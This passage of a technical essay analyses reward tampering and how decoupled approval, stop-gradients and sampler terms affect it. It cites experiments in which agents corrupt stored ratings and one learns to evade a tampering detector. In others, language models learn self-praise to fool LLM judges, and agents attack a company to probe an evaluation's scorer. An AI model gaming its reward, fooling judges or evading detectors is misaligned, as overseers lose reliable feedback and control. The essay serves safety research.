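Overwriting a file violates the assumption of additive corruption because it replaces the rating instead of adding to it. Suppose taking B sets every recorded rating to 10. The update in the third row becomes −5.0, and the decoupled average is −0.125. The average still has the right sign, but it is half as large because the ratings recorded after B contain no information. For any p, the average is −p(1 − p)², so the correction fades quickly as p approaches 1, and an agent that always tampered could not learn to stop.

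### Where the queries come from

Independent draws are not enough on their own. The corruption term vanishes only if the score function averages to zero, which requires the queries to come from the current policy. Suppose the designers want to know more about B and ask about it 80 percent of the time, while the agent still takes each action half of the time. The score function then averages

0.2 × (−0.5) + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.3

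The average corruption is 5, so it contributes 5 × 0.3 = +1.5 to the average update. The true ratings contribute −0.1. The total is +1.4, so the agent learns to tamper even though the query and the action are independent.

The importance weights from the first section (2.5 for A and 0.625 for B) bring the average back to −0.25 but increase the standard deviation from 3.7 to 4.8. Any rule that favours informative queries would need a similar correction if the resulting ratings went directly into the policy update.

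The action taken needs no such correction. If the agent took B only 10 percent of the time, while the queries still came from the policy with equal probabilities, the average corruption would be 1 instead of 5. Either number is multiplied by zero, so the average update would still be −0.25, but the standard deviation would fall to 1.7. Designers can therefore let the agent act more cautiously than the policy they are training, although in a larger problem this also changes which states the agent visits.

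### Q-learning and the confounding problem

The second algorithm is based on Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q(s,k) for each action in each state. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally picks one at random. In the decoupled version, the system draws the query in the same way, independently of the action, and moves the estimate for the query towards the recorded rating:

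Q(s,k) ← (1 − η) Q(s,k) + η d̃, with η = η₀ / (M(s) × π_K(k|s))

Here η₀ is a small constant, M(s) is the number of visits to the state and π_K(k|s) is the probability of drawing k as the query. Dividing by this probability makes the step larger for actions that are rarely queried. If A is drawn with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.9, a rating of A moves A's estimate nine times as far towards the recorded rating as a rating of B moves B's.

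On average, each estimate then moves by the same fraction β = η₀/M(s) of its distance to the target, however often the system asks about it. If c̄ is the average corruption at that step, the average change in an estimate is

β (δ(s,k) + c̄ − Q(s,k))

The corruption c̄ is the same for all queries, so it cancels when we subtract the change for one query from the change for another. The gap between any two estimates therefore moves towards the gap between the true ratings, and Uesato and colleagues prove that it converges to the true gap. The estimates may still contain some corruption, but they eventually rank the actions correctly.

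Without the division by the query's probability, the algorithm's estimates can favour the action with the lower expected rating. When Uesato and colleagues ran this version on the two-action example, the estimates favoured B on almost all steps, even though the query is independent of the taken action at every step and the expected recorded rating is always 1 point higher for A than for B.

They explain this by *confounding*, a misleading correlation produced by a common cause. Here the common cause is the changing policy, which determines both what the agent tends to do and what the system tends to ask about. Suppose the action with the higher estimate has a probability of 0.9:

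| | While the estimates favour B | While the estimates favour A |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of taking B | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Average corruption | 9 | 1 |
| Average recorded rating of A | 10 | 2 |
| Average recorded rating of B | 9 | 1 |
| Share of queries about A | 0.1 | 0.9 |

A gets the higher rating in both columns. But if training spends equal time in each, A's average rating is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 and B's is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2, because most ratings of B come from periods when the agent is tampering. Weighting each rating by one over its query's probability gives 6 for A and 5 for B, restoring the true gap of 1.

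In practice, the estimates favour B for longer than they favour A. While they favour B, the system rarely asks for ratings of A, so the estimate for A rises slowly towards 10 and the estimate for B stays near 9. When A overtakes B, the agent mostly stops tampering, and frequent ratings of about 2 quickly pull the estimate for A down again. Uesato and colleagues observed this pattern of slow rises and sudden drops.

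The policy gradient needs no extra correction, because the score function already divides by the query's probability. But a reward model fitted to decoupled ratings from an entire training run could have the same problem. If the designers pooled the table's ratings without weighting them, the model would learn a reward of 2.8 for A and 8.2 for B, and a policy trained on it would tamper.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) reports a related failure. An agent played the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earns a higher reward in the current round, so with a discount factor of 0 the agent should have learned to defect, but Q-learning sometimes learned to cooperate. Confounding could explain this too, since an agent that usually cooperates also usually faces its own earlier cooperation. Moving each learner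 between copies of the environment solved the problem in this test but worked poorly in a simulated news recommender. In both this test and the decoupled Q-learning example, the learning algorithm can produce unwanted behaviour even though the formal objective gives no reason for it.

### Tests in small simulated worlds

Uesato and colleagues ran each algorithm 100 times on the two-action example. They drew the starting estimates from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3 and measured how often each algorithm favoured A.

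| Algorithm | Runs that favoured A more than 80% of the time |
|---|---|
| Decoupled Q-learning, with correction | 98% |
| Decoupled Q-learning, without correction | 15% |
| Coupled Q-learning | 0% |
| Decoupled policy gradient | 95% |
| Coupled policy gradient | 0% |

Without the correction, the result of decoupled Q-learning depended on the starting estimates. When these were 0 for A and −1 for B, the algorithm often learned to prefer A, because the agent seldom took B early in training, so the ratings contained little corruption. Coupled Q-learning immediately learned to tamper from the same estimates. The decoupled policy gradient failed when the starting policy favoured B so strongly that the agent hardly explored A.

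Uesato and colleagues also generated 1,000 random worlds with ten states and four actions each, in which the corruption was larger than the rewards. A program that had learned each task without corruption supplied the approval ratings, and a run counted as a success if the agent earned more than 80 percent of that program's true reward. The decoupled policy gradient succeeded in all 1,000 worlds and the coupled one in 35 percent. On average, the coupled agents received higher recorded ratings but lower true ratings than the decoupled agents. The worlds were designed to satisfy the assumption of additive corruption, and the simulated rater could judge every query accurately, so the results confirm the mathematics but don't test either assumption.

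Even where the assumptions hold, the agent may try a tampering action, and the algorithms only avoid reinforcing it afterwards. Shah considers this acceptable if each act of tampering has a small effect and serious harm would take many such acts. But a single act may cause serious harm if the agent rewrites the program that computes its reward.

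## What a stop-gradient removes and what it leaves

Separate sampling keeps additive tampering out of the average update by changing which action the rater scores. A stop-gradient is simpler. It leaves the sampling alone and tells the software to treat the rating as a constant. Whether that changes anything depends on how the policy influences the rating. The policy's parameters determine which outputs the rater sees, they may also appear in the formula that computes the rating, and the outputs may change what the rater likes over time. Designers can include or cut each of these routes separately.

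### A constant rating still rewards tampering

Machine-learning software computes an update by differentiating a *loss*, a quantity that training lowers. The loss for the plain policy gradient is

loss = −sg(d) × log π(a|s)

where d is the recorded rating and sg marks the stop-gradient. Differentiating this and reversing the sign gives d × ∇ log π(a|s), the update from the first section.

A stop-gradient has no effect in the tampering example from the previous section, where taking B adds 10 to the recorded rating. The average update under coupled sampling is still +2.25, towards tampering, because a number that a person typed has no derivative to remove.

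The update doesn't need a gradient through the rating, because it uses the correlation between actions and ratings. The score function averages to zero, so the average update equals the covariance of the rating and the score function. Here the recorded ratings are 1 for A and 10 for B, which are 4.5 below and above their mean. The score function is −0.5 for A and +0.5 for B, so the covariance is 4.5 × 0.5 = 2.25. This covariance includes any effect an action has on its own recorded rating. A stop-gradient can't remove that effect, but drawing the query separately does.

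### Ratings that software can differentiate

A stop-gradient does matter when a neural network produces the rating. Suppose a policy outputs a number x, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and a reward model scores it −(x − 3)². The software can differentiate the score with respect to x and pass the result back to the policy's mean, which gives an average gradient of 4. With a stop-gradient on the score, the gradient through this path is 0.

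The policy gradient also gives 4 on average in this case, without differentiating the score, but the standard deviation of one sample rises from 2 to about 9.3. For a separate reward model, the stop-gradient therefore changes how the gradient is estimated and how noisy the estimate is, but not which way training moves the policy.

If the judge shares parameters with the policy, the direction can change too. The derivative of the average rating then has two terms:

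E[d × ∇ log π(a|s)] + E[∇d]

The first term of the gradient comes from changing how often the policy takes each action, and the second comes from changing the judge's ratings. Suppose θ, the log-odds that the policy takes B, also affects the judge, which rates A at 1 + θ and B at θ. At θ = 0, the first term is −0.25, as it would be with a fixed judge. The second is +1, because raising θ raises both ratings equally. Without a stop-gradient, the total of +0.75 trains the agent towards B, although the judge always rates A one point higher. The stop-gradient removes the second term, leaving −0.25, which trains the agent towards A.

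*SAIL* (Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) deliberately keeps a derivative of this kind. In one version of the method, a language model sometimes labels pairs of replies using its own DPO rewards, and the update includes the effect of the parameters on those labels. Suppose the model's reward for one reply is 1 higher than for the other, so it labels the first reply as better with probability 0.73. If the update treats the labels as constants, their effects cancel out on average and the model learns nothing from them. If the update also differentiates the label probabilities, the average derivative with respect to the gap in rewards is 0.73 × 0.27 × 1, or about 0.20, which widens the gap whether or not the model labeled the replies correctly.

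The experiments are consistent with this. When Ding and colleagues added self-labelling but no new replies to DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the average reward gap on held-out comparisons rose from 3.32 to 4.30. The win rate against the dataset's preferred replies, as judged by GPT-4, fell from 39.1 to 36.4 percent. But on the smaller Phi-3 model, the win rate rose from 34.2 to 40.9 percent, so greater confidence did not always make the replies worse.

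### The policy as sampler

In online preference learning, the policy also produces the replies that raters compare. If F is the log-probability that the model assigns to a rater's answer, training should raise its average over pairs drawn from the policy. The derivative of this average again has two terms:

E[F × ∇ log π(pair)] + E[∇F]

The first term, the *sampler term*, changes which pairs the policy will draw later. The second improves the predictions for the pairs already drawn. Online DPO usually drops the sampler term. *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (Shi, Zhou and Du, 2024) does so by definition, putting a stop-gradient around the sampling probabilities even when they depend on the current parameters.

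The two-action example shows what the sampler term does. Suppose raters prefer A with probability 0.73, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. The reference policy picks each action half the time and DPO's constant β is 1, so the model's reward gap equals the policy's log-odds of A. The derivatives with respect to this gap are:

| Model's reward gap | Prediction term | Sampler term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
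| 0 | +0.116 | 0 | +0.116 |
| 0.8 | +0.018 | −0.017 | about 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.020 | −0.020 |

Training settles at the raters' true gap of 1 without the sampler term and at about 0.8 with it. When a pair contains two As or two Bs, either reply is equally likely to be preferred, so no model can predict the choice better than chance. The choice in a mixed pair is partly predictable. The sampler term therefore favours policies that produce more mixed pairs, and these policies choose A less often than the raters' preferences warrant. Ding and colleagues consider this push towards varied replies an advantage because it encourages exploration. It can help when the policy would otherwise stop trying good replies, but in this example it only introduces an error.

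Shi and colleagues show that training can be fast without the sampler term. They analysed a small set of possible replies with rewards between 0 and 1 and assumed exact gradients. When pairs were drawn uniformly from all replies, the largest error in any reward gap after T updates was at most 0.588ᵀ. With a mixture of samplers similar to PILAF's, it was at most 0.611 to the power (2ᵀ − 1). After five updates, these bounds are 0.07 and about 0.0000002. The mixture's advantage is smaller with noisy gradients.

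They also trained language models for three rounds on Safe-RLHF, a dataset of prompts about safety. The win rate against the starting model was 73.3 percent with replies from the reference policy, 78.3 percent with replies from the current policy and 80.7 percent with the mixture. The reward model that labelled the replies also determined these win rates, so they are only weak evidence of human preferences. All three versions treated the sampling probabilities as constants, so fresh replies can help even if the update ignores how the parameters affect the sampling.

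### Methods that keep the sampler term

*PARL* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) argues that leaving out the sampler term gives reward learning the wrong objective. It treats training as a *bilevel* problem, in which one optimization contains another. The inner problem finds the best policy θ*(ν) for a reward model with parameters ν. The outer problem chooses ν so that the reward model predicts raters' answers about that policy's behaviour. Changing ν therefore changes both the predictions and the behaviour that raters see.

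To compute the second effect, PARL needs to know how the best policy shifts when the reward model changes. At the best policy, the gradient of the expected reward V is zero. Differentiating that condition gives

∇_ν θ* = −∇²_νθ V × (∇²_θ V)⁻¹

The first factor measures how a change in the reward model alters the policy's gradient, and the second converts this into a shift in the policy. The derivation assumes that each reward model has a single best policy. Chakraborty and colleagues report that PARL needed up to 63 percent fewer samples on simulated robot tasks. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) applies a bilevel method to similar tasks with 500 comparisons per run, but replaces the human rater with a script that always prefers the clip with the higher true reward.

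Inverting a matrix of second derivatives is impractical for a language model with billions of parameters. SAIL avoids the inversion by using the formula that links DPO's rewards to the best policy. This turns the two problems into one and produces the two terms above. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the version with the sampler term and labels from a reward model won 47.2 percent of comparisons, against 39.1 percent for DPO. A version that combined the sampler term with self-labelling won 50.4 percent.

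However, both versions also trained on new replies and the DPO baseline did not, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the sampler term. Ding and colleagues also multiplied the added terms by 0.2 or 0.3 instead of using the full derivative. In the version with self-labelling, training could become unstable when this factor exceeded 0.4.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation in *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment*. For a simple class of policies, their guarantee that the SAIL objective has a single peak holds only near the starting parameters, where β times the distance from the start is below about 0.174 (a distance of 1.74 when β = 0.1). Farther away, a part of the curvature that comes from the sampler term can outweigh the rest. They add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, which extends the guarantee to a larger region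 if the penalty is strong enough.

In the tests on general instructions, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model won 22 percent of comparisons when trained with DPO, 23 percent with SAIL and 34 percent with SAIL plus the penalty. Plain SAIL had almost no advantage over DPO here. The results are also weak evidence about the sampler term, because the algorithm as printed differentiates the loss on replies it has already drawn, which produces only the prediction term. The convergence proof, however, assumes an unbiased estimate of the whole derivative.

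*Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) modifies the same objective to allow for uncertainty about the raters, by minimizing the largest loss over a set of possible rater models. This change doesn't determine whether the update should include the sampler term.

### When outputs change the rater's taste

An agent can also change its ratings by changing what people like. Suppose a news app chooses how sensational to make its headlines, x, and a reader's favourite level is u. The reader's rating is 2xu − x², which is highest at x = u. Reading sensational headlines also gives the reader a taste for them, so that

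u = 1 + 0.2x

An update that treats u as a constant uses the derivative 2u − 2x. Substituting the formula for u gives 2 − 1.6x, which is zero at x = 1.25. An update that includes x's influence on u substitutes the formula into the rating first, giving 2x − 0.6x², and then takes the derivative, 2 − 1.2x, which is zero at x ≈ 1.67.

| | Taste held constant | Influence included |
|---|---|---|
| Level of sensationalism x | 1.25 | 1.67 |
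| Reader's taste u | 1.25 | 1.33 |
| Rating by the new taste | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| Rating by the original taste (u = 1) | 0.94 | 0.56 |

When the gradient includes the headlines' influence on the reader's taste, training produces headlines more sensational than even the changed reader likes best, because the stronger taste raises the ratings. A stop-gradient that treats taste as constant removes this incentive, but the reader's taste still moves from 1 to 1.25.

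*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) gives general terms for these two outcomes. A model is *performatively stable* if, on the data produced by using it, no other model does better. It is *performatively optimal* if it does best when each model is judged on the data that its own use would produce. The level 1.25 is stable and 1.67 is optimal.

Repeated retraining can find the stable point. If the app starts at x = 1, the reader's taste becomes 1.2. The app adjusts to 1.2, the taste becomes 1.24, and the levels converge to 1.25. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges when the loss is smooth and strongly convex (it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere) and the data respond weakly enough to the model. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge.

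The outcome in the example depends on the coefficient being 0.2. If it were 0.6, retraining with taste held constant would still settle at x = 2.5, but including the influence on taste would give a rating of 2x + 0.2x², which grows without limit as headlines become more sensational. If the coefficient were 1 or more, even retraining with taste held constant would increase x forever.

### Fixed points and sampled scores

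In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson (2023) apply these ideas to an AI system that predicts events its predictions can influence. Suppose that when the system publishes a probability p that a bank will fail, the true probability becomes 0.2 + 0.5p. A prediction of 0.4 is a *fixed point*, because the true probability is then also 0.4. If the system is scored by squared error, where lower is better, its average loss at 0.4 is 0.24. Predicting 0 reduces the average loss to 0.20, even though the bank still fails with probability 0.2. The loss is lower because this prediction makes failure rarer, which makes the outcome easier to predict.

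With a stop-gradient on the true probability, the system can't gain from making outcomes easier to predict. Treutlein and Hudson prove that the stable predictions are then exactly the fixed points. They consider this safer because the system reports its real beliefs and doesn't choose among fixed points according to its score. But the process may still arrive at a harmful fixed point, and a system might influence events to find a fixed point at all.

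The result also depends on how the software computes the gradient. If it differentiates the score for an outcome that has already occurred, it treats the outcome as given, and training moves the predictions towards a fixed point. If it samples predictions and reinforces those with high scores, the gradient includes the predictions' influence on outcomes, because that influence affects the correlation between predictions and scores. A stop-gradient in the loss doesn't prevent this, for the same reason it didn't prevent tampering.

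In the news example, a sampled policy gradient would move toward 1.67 if each headline changed the reader's taste before the reader rated it. If taste changed only with the average headline over many weeks, one headline would hardly affect its own rating, and the same update would settle near 1.25. Drawing the rated headline independently of the one shown also leads to 1.25, even when taste changes immediately, because the average update then treats the reader's average taste as a constant. Treutlein and Hudson point out that decoupled approval can therefore substitute for a stop-gradient when nobody can differentiate the score.

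### Hidden incentives

Even if the update ignores an influence, another part of training may reward it. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *hidden* if a behaviour would improve performance but that improvement doesn't lead the learner to adopt it. They warn that changing the training procedure can reveal the incentive even if the reward stays the same.

Krueger and colleagues tested this with population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20 percent with copies of the best 20 percent. One test was the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, where cooperating costs half a point now and adds one point to the next reward. A learner that always cooperates earns 0 per round, and one that always defects earns −0.5. Learners trained alone with a policy gradient almost always defected, as intended. When they added selection among large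 populations, learners often cooperated, because selection was based on rewards that already included the benefit of earlier cooperation.

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, *context swapping*, moves learners between copies of the environment. A learner that cooperates still loses half a point, but the extra point goes to the next learner in that copy. Context swapping nearly eliminated cooperation in most tests, though with only ten learners and selection after every step, learners still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

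In the simulated news recommender, where swapping worked poorly, showing an article to a type of user increased that type's interest in the article's topic, and users who disliked the top article became less likely to return. Selecting recommenders by accuracy made them accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users shift faster. The extra shift appeared only among recommenders with more than 60 percent accuracy. At lower accuracies, selection led to less shift than ordinary training.

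Ordinary training changed the simulated users too, because the environment was built that way. Krueger and colleagues stress that removing an incentive to change people's preferences is different from adding an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer removing the incentive, because people should remain free to change their minds when they hear a good argument.

### When to cut each route

A judge that shares parameters with the policy is the easiest case to test. Researchers could train two copies of a model, one with a stop-gradient on the judge and one without, and have people who took no part in training rate the replies from both. If the model's own ratings rise faster without the stop-gradient but the people's ratings don't, the extra gain comes from changing the judge, and the designers should block the gradient through it.

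The missing experiment on the sampler would vary only the weight of the sampler term, from 0 to 1, and keep the policy's replies, the number of labels and the learning rate the same. It should include reward models too simple to fit all the raters' answers. In the two-action example, the model can represent the raters' preferences exactly, so the sampler term only does harm. But a model that can't avoid errors might do better if its training accounted for how its parameters affect the replies on which those errors matter.

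Measurement can answer only part of the question about the rater's taste. Developers could randomly assign users to different versions of a product and ask them to rate the same set of outputs at the start and again months later. If the ratings changed equally in all groups, there would be little influence on taste for the update to include. If the groups diverged, someone would still have to decide whether the earlier or the later taste should count, and users could say whether they welcome the change.

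Some systems are meant to influence people. Krueger and colleagues mention a program that warns drivers of predicted collisions. Its predictions turn out wrong when the drivers brake in time. Training that ignored the effect of the warnings would leave out their purpose, which is to prevent collisions.

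## Whether separate sampling stops tampering

Separate sampling provably removes tampering from the average update if an action changes every rating by the same amount. The small simulated worlds in which Uesato and colleagues tested it had this property by design. At DeepMind, Kumar and colleagues built a harder test called REALab, a simulated 3D world where actions corrupt ratings through the simulation's physics rather than by a rule written in advance.

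### Ratings stored in movable blocks

In REALab, the rater's program stores each rating as the distance between two blocks, a base block and an offset block, and the agent learns from the distance it reads back. The agent can push, carry or throw these blocks like any other object. Most simulations instead send the reward to the learning algorithm through a channel that nothing inside the simulation can affect.

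Suppose the base block is at position 0 and the rating is 1, so the program puts the offset block at 1. If the agent pushes the offset block to 6, it reads a rating of 6, but the program puts the block back in place for the next rating. If the agent instead pushes the base block to −5, the program keeps placing the offset block as if the base were still at 0, and every later rating is 5 points too high. The blocks are a crude model of a human rater, in which a brief shift in the ratings represents a momentary error in what the person reports and a permanent shift represents a lasting change in their preferences.

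In the main task, Unlock Door, the agent collects apples. Small apples in a large room are worth 1 point each. A large apple worth 10 points lies behind a door, which opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best strategy is to collect the small ones first.

### Results on Unlock Door

Uesato and colleagues trained one agent with secure rewards, which it received directly instead of through the blocks. This agent's neural network then rated the other agents' actions. It rated each action by how much the action's predicted return exceeded the average over all available actions, and it was not designed to penalize tampering. An episode counted as tampering if the recorded rating ever differed from the true one by more than 10 points.

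| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Coupled Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled Q-learning, without correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled Q-learning, with correction | 12% | 11.9 |
| Coupled policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |
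| Secure rewards, with tampering detector | 2% | 14.4 |

The agent with secure rewards disturbed a block in 6 percent of episodes, although it had nothing to gain from moving one. This is roughly the rate of accidental disturbances on this task, and the decoupled policy gradient matched it. The standard agent, which added up rewards over time, went straight to the blocks and carried them around, ignoring the apples.

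Most of the improvement came from replacing long-term rewards with myopic approval, which cut tampering from 78 percent to 26 percent with Q-learning and 18 percent with the policy gradient, even without separate sampling. An agent trained only on the next rating has no incentive to walk over to a block. The coupled Q-learning agent collected apples until its route happened to pass a block, threw the block to get a high rating, and then resumed the task. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of myopia, because the approval ratings also gave the agent information from the rating network about how to play the game.

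The comparison between coupled and decoupled agents is cleaner, since only the sampling differs. With Q-learning, tampering exceeded the accident rate by 20 percentage points under coupled sampling and by 13 under decoupled sampling. Correcting for the probability of each query, which prevented confounding in the two-action example, reduced the excess to 6 points. Some excess may have remained because the correction works less well with a neural network than with a separate estimate for each action.

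Each figure is the average of two training runs, or three for the standard agent. Tampering rates varied by less than 3 percentage points between runs of the same algorithm, except for the standard agent, whose rates varied by 20. The reductions from separate sampling are therefore probably real. Returns varied by up to 1 point between runs, so the policy gradient's gain from 13.4 to 13.7 could be due to chance. The coupled agent tampered three times as often and still collected almost as many apples.

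Separate sampling may matter more when a single action can do more. In REALab an action is a small movement, and tampering usually takes several. An office assistant whose actions are instructions such as "run this program" could tamper in a single action. Myopic training with coupled ratings would then reinforce that action, because the inflated rating would arrive immediately.

### The detector that the agent learned to bypass

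Another approach is to detect tampering and penalize it. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network on labelled examples to estimate the probability that an agent was tampering. They subtracted a penalty proportional to this probability from the reward, and ended the episode if the probability exceeded 0.5.

In preliminary tests, the detector caught every episode with tampering by a standard agent that hadn't been part of its training data. When the researchers added it to the agent with secure rewards, disturbances of the blocks fell from 6 to 2 percent.

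But an agent that trained against the detector, with its rewards stored in the blocks, eventually learned to get around it, though this took longer than learning to tamper without a detector. By the end, the agent tampered in 84 percent of episodes, and in 46 percent it did so without the detector ending the episode. It spun between the two blocks and moved each a little at a time, whereas the standard agent had moved only one block. The preliminary tests did not reveal this weakness because no agent in them both trained against the detector and stood to gain from tampering.

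A detector can be combined with separate sampling, so that the penalty discourages the tampering it detects and separate sampling avoids reinforcing the tampering it misses. Developers could also keep the detector out of training and use it only to decide whether to release a system. The agent would then get no reward for evading the detector, as long as the developers didn't keep retraining until a system happened to pass.

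### Seek-Avoid and learning by imitation

In a second task, Seek-Avoid, the agent has to collect some objects and avoid others. The standard agent tampered in 68 percent of episodes. The agents that learned from approval tampered in 1 percent, except for decoupled Q-learning with the correction, which tampered in 3 percent. The policy gradient's mean return was 14.4 with coupled sampling and 13.7 with decoupled sampling. Separate sampling made no clear difference here, because the agents that learned from approval rarely tampered even with coupled sampling.

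This is probably because Uesato and colleagues had trained the rating network for this task with a penalty for tampering, so its ratings already discouraged it. Networks trained without the penalty often disturbed the blocks when they played the game themselves, and agents that learned from their ratings did too. Separate sampling can only protect the rater's preferences from interference, so if the rater prefers a route that knocks over the blocks, the agent will learn that route.

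The researchers also tried replacing ratings with demonstrations. With secure feedback, agents that imitated a good player had a mean return of 14.0 on Unlock Door. When the player's actions reached them through the blocks, the return fell to roughly half with one method and a quarter with another. The blocks encoded each action as a whole number, and adding 2 to that number turns it into a different action, whereas adding 2 to every rating doesn't change which action is best.

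### How far the results carry

These results date from 2020, and the ratings came from a network that had learned to play the game well, not from a human. The network gave a rating at each of about 100 million steps. A person giving one rating per second for 2,000 hours a year would need about 14 years to give that many. Many of the agents reached their final performance much sooner, but Uesato and colleagues did not try to reduce the number of ratings.

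The tampering rates also depended on where the blocks stood. Kumar and colleagues report that agents didn't discover tampering when the blocks were too far from the apples, so the researchers had to move the blocks closer. The 78 percent therefore doesn't estimate how often agents would tamper elsewhere. They call REALab a "valid but incomplete unit test" because an agent that tampers there shouldn't be trusted with real ratings, but one that doesn't might still tamper in the real world, where there are many more ways to do it.

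No later test of decoupled approval with language models appears to have been published, although a limited search could have missed one. The closest is an experiment in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025), in which two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters did a task and then graded their own work. In one condition the grade was the reward, while in another the models still graded themselves but the reward came from an external measure of accuracy.

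On summarization, the models' grades exceeded their accuracy by about 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the grade was the reward, and by about 0.55 when it wasn't. Africa and Ting also call their remedy decoupling, but they mean replacing the corruptible rating with a reliable one. Separate sampling is meant for when every available rating is corruptible.

The problem also occurs outside simulations. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation seem to have done so mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

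### Corruption that favours its own query

The proof for separate sampling fails if an action raises ratings only for queries about itself. Uesato and colleagues call such actions *self-aggrandizing actions*. For example, an assistant might send its user a message about how useful such messages are. REALab can't test this case, because moving a block shifts the next rating regardless of which action is being rated.

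In the two-action example, suppose taking B adds 10 to the rating only when B is also the query. A still deserves 1 and B deserves 0, and p is the probability of B. When the system asks about B, the agent has also taken B with probability p, so B's average recorded rating is 10p. A's is always 1. The average update to the log-odds of B is p(1 − p) times the difference:

p(1 − p)(10p − 1)

Under coupled sampling, the average update is 9p(1 − p), as before.

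| Probability of B | Average update, coupled | Average update, decoupled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | +0.09 | −0.009 |
| 0.05 | +0.43 | −0.024 |
| 0.1 | +0.81 | 0 |
| 0.2 | +1.44 | +0.16 |
| 0.5 | +2.25 | +1.00 |

Separate sampling reduces tampering only while B's probability is below 0.1. In that range, training makes B rarer, which makes the inflated rating rarer too. Above 0.1, each increase in B's probability makes the next increase larger at first, and the agent ends up tampering almost all the time. If the tampering action deserves g points less than the alternative and adds c points to its own rating, the threshold is g/c. An action that is only slightly worse than the alternative but greatly inflates its own rating is therefore dangerous even if the policy rarely chooses it.

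Uesato and colleagues suspect that weaker guarantees are possible when self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough. The formula supports this for the average update, but a single unlucky draw can move the policy past the threshold. With p = 0.05, the taken action and the query are both B once in 400 steps on average. When that happens, the update is 10 × 0.95 = 9.5, which raises B's probability above 0.99 if the learning rate is 1, but only to about 0.055 if it is 0.01.

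A language model's message can affect the ratings of a whole class of replies. If an assistant persuades its user that bold investments are best, the user may give higher ratings to every reply that recommends such an investment. The taken action and the query can therefore match by belonging to the same class, even though the model almost never produces the same long reply twice. The relevant probability is the share of such replies among everything the model writes, which can easily exceed the threshold.

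### Replies that praise themselves

A rater normally has to read a reply to rate it, so the reply itself can influence the rater. Suppose reply B includes praise of itself, and this adds 10 points to its rating regardless of what the agent did before. The recorded ratings are then always 1 for A and 10 for B. The average update is 9p(1 − p) with either kind of sampling, so separate sampling gives no protection against this.

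Language models do learn to write such replies when another language model rates them. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer science questions, using a judge that checked each answer against a list of criteria. One model first learned from answers that a larger model wrote while seeing the criteria, then trained on the judge's scores. After 600 steps of this second stage, a keyword search flagged 75.2 percent of its replies for describing their own correctness or compliance. In one case, the model was asked to derive a physics formula. It claimed that its reply was factual and met the criteria, and the judge gave the reply full marks.

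The same judge then regraded the flagged replies after being told to give no credit for such claims. The average score of all replies fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Another model rarely praised itself. Its first stage was different, with the larger model giving feedback on the smaller one's own attempts. The search flagged 1.7 percent of its replies, and regrading lowered its score only from 0.894 to 0.889. How often a model praises itself therefore depends on its earlier training as well as on the judge.

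Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced reward hacking in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. In their training environment, CHERRL, the reward is an ordinary judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 if a second judge finds a particular feature, such as self-praise. The software records the two parts separately, so researchers can see when a model starts to collect the bonus while its work gets worse.

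When trained on instructions, a 4-billion-parameter model took 478 steps to reach this point. Self-praise was at first less common in good replies than in bad ones, which may have delayed its discovery. The model ended up scoring 23.7 on a test of following instructions, compared with 33.3 after training without the bonus and 31.7 before this training. On health questions, it scored 36.1 with the bonus and 47.4 without it. Under coupled sampling, then, if a behaviour that earns a bonus is rare at first, its rarity may only delay the problem.

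Developers can add criteria that penalize self-praise. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an earlier project that did so after its models wrote long evaluations of their own work to fool the judge. But such criteria work like the tampering detector in REALab, and a model may learn to praise itself in ways they don't cover.

None of these experiments used human raters, and people may be less easily convinced by a reply that simply claims to be correct. The system could also describe the query in neutral terms, so that the rater never reads the persuasive text. This is practical if the query is to overwrite a file, but it's much harder to judge an essay or medical advice from a description.

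### The costs of separate sampling

Without tampering, separate sampling makes the updates no noisier, because the query comes from the same policy as the taken action. But even rare tampering adds a lot of noise. Suppose taking B adds 10 to every rating, as in the original example, and B's probability has already fallen to 0.05. The average decoupled update is about −0.05, which is in the right direction, but the standard deviation of a single update is 0.49. It takes more than 100 ratings for the standard error to shrink to the size of the average update. This hardly matters with a simulated rater, but human ratings are expensive.

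Rating an action that the agent never carries out is also harder, because the person has to imagine what would happen. Uesato and colleagues suggest asking about larger units of behaviour. For example, many more people could say whether a robot should go to the kitchen than whether it should increase the current to its left motor.

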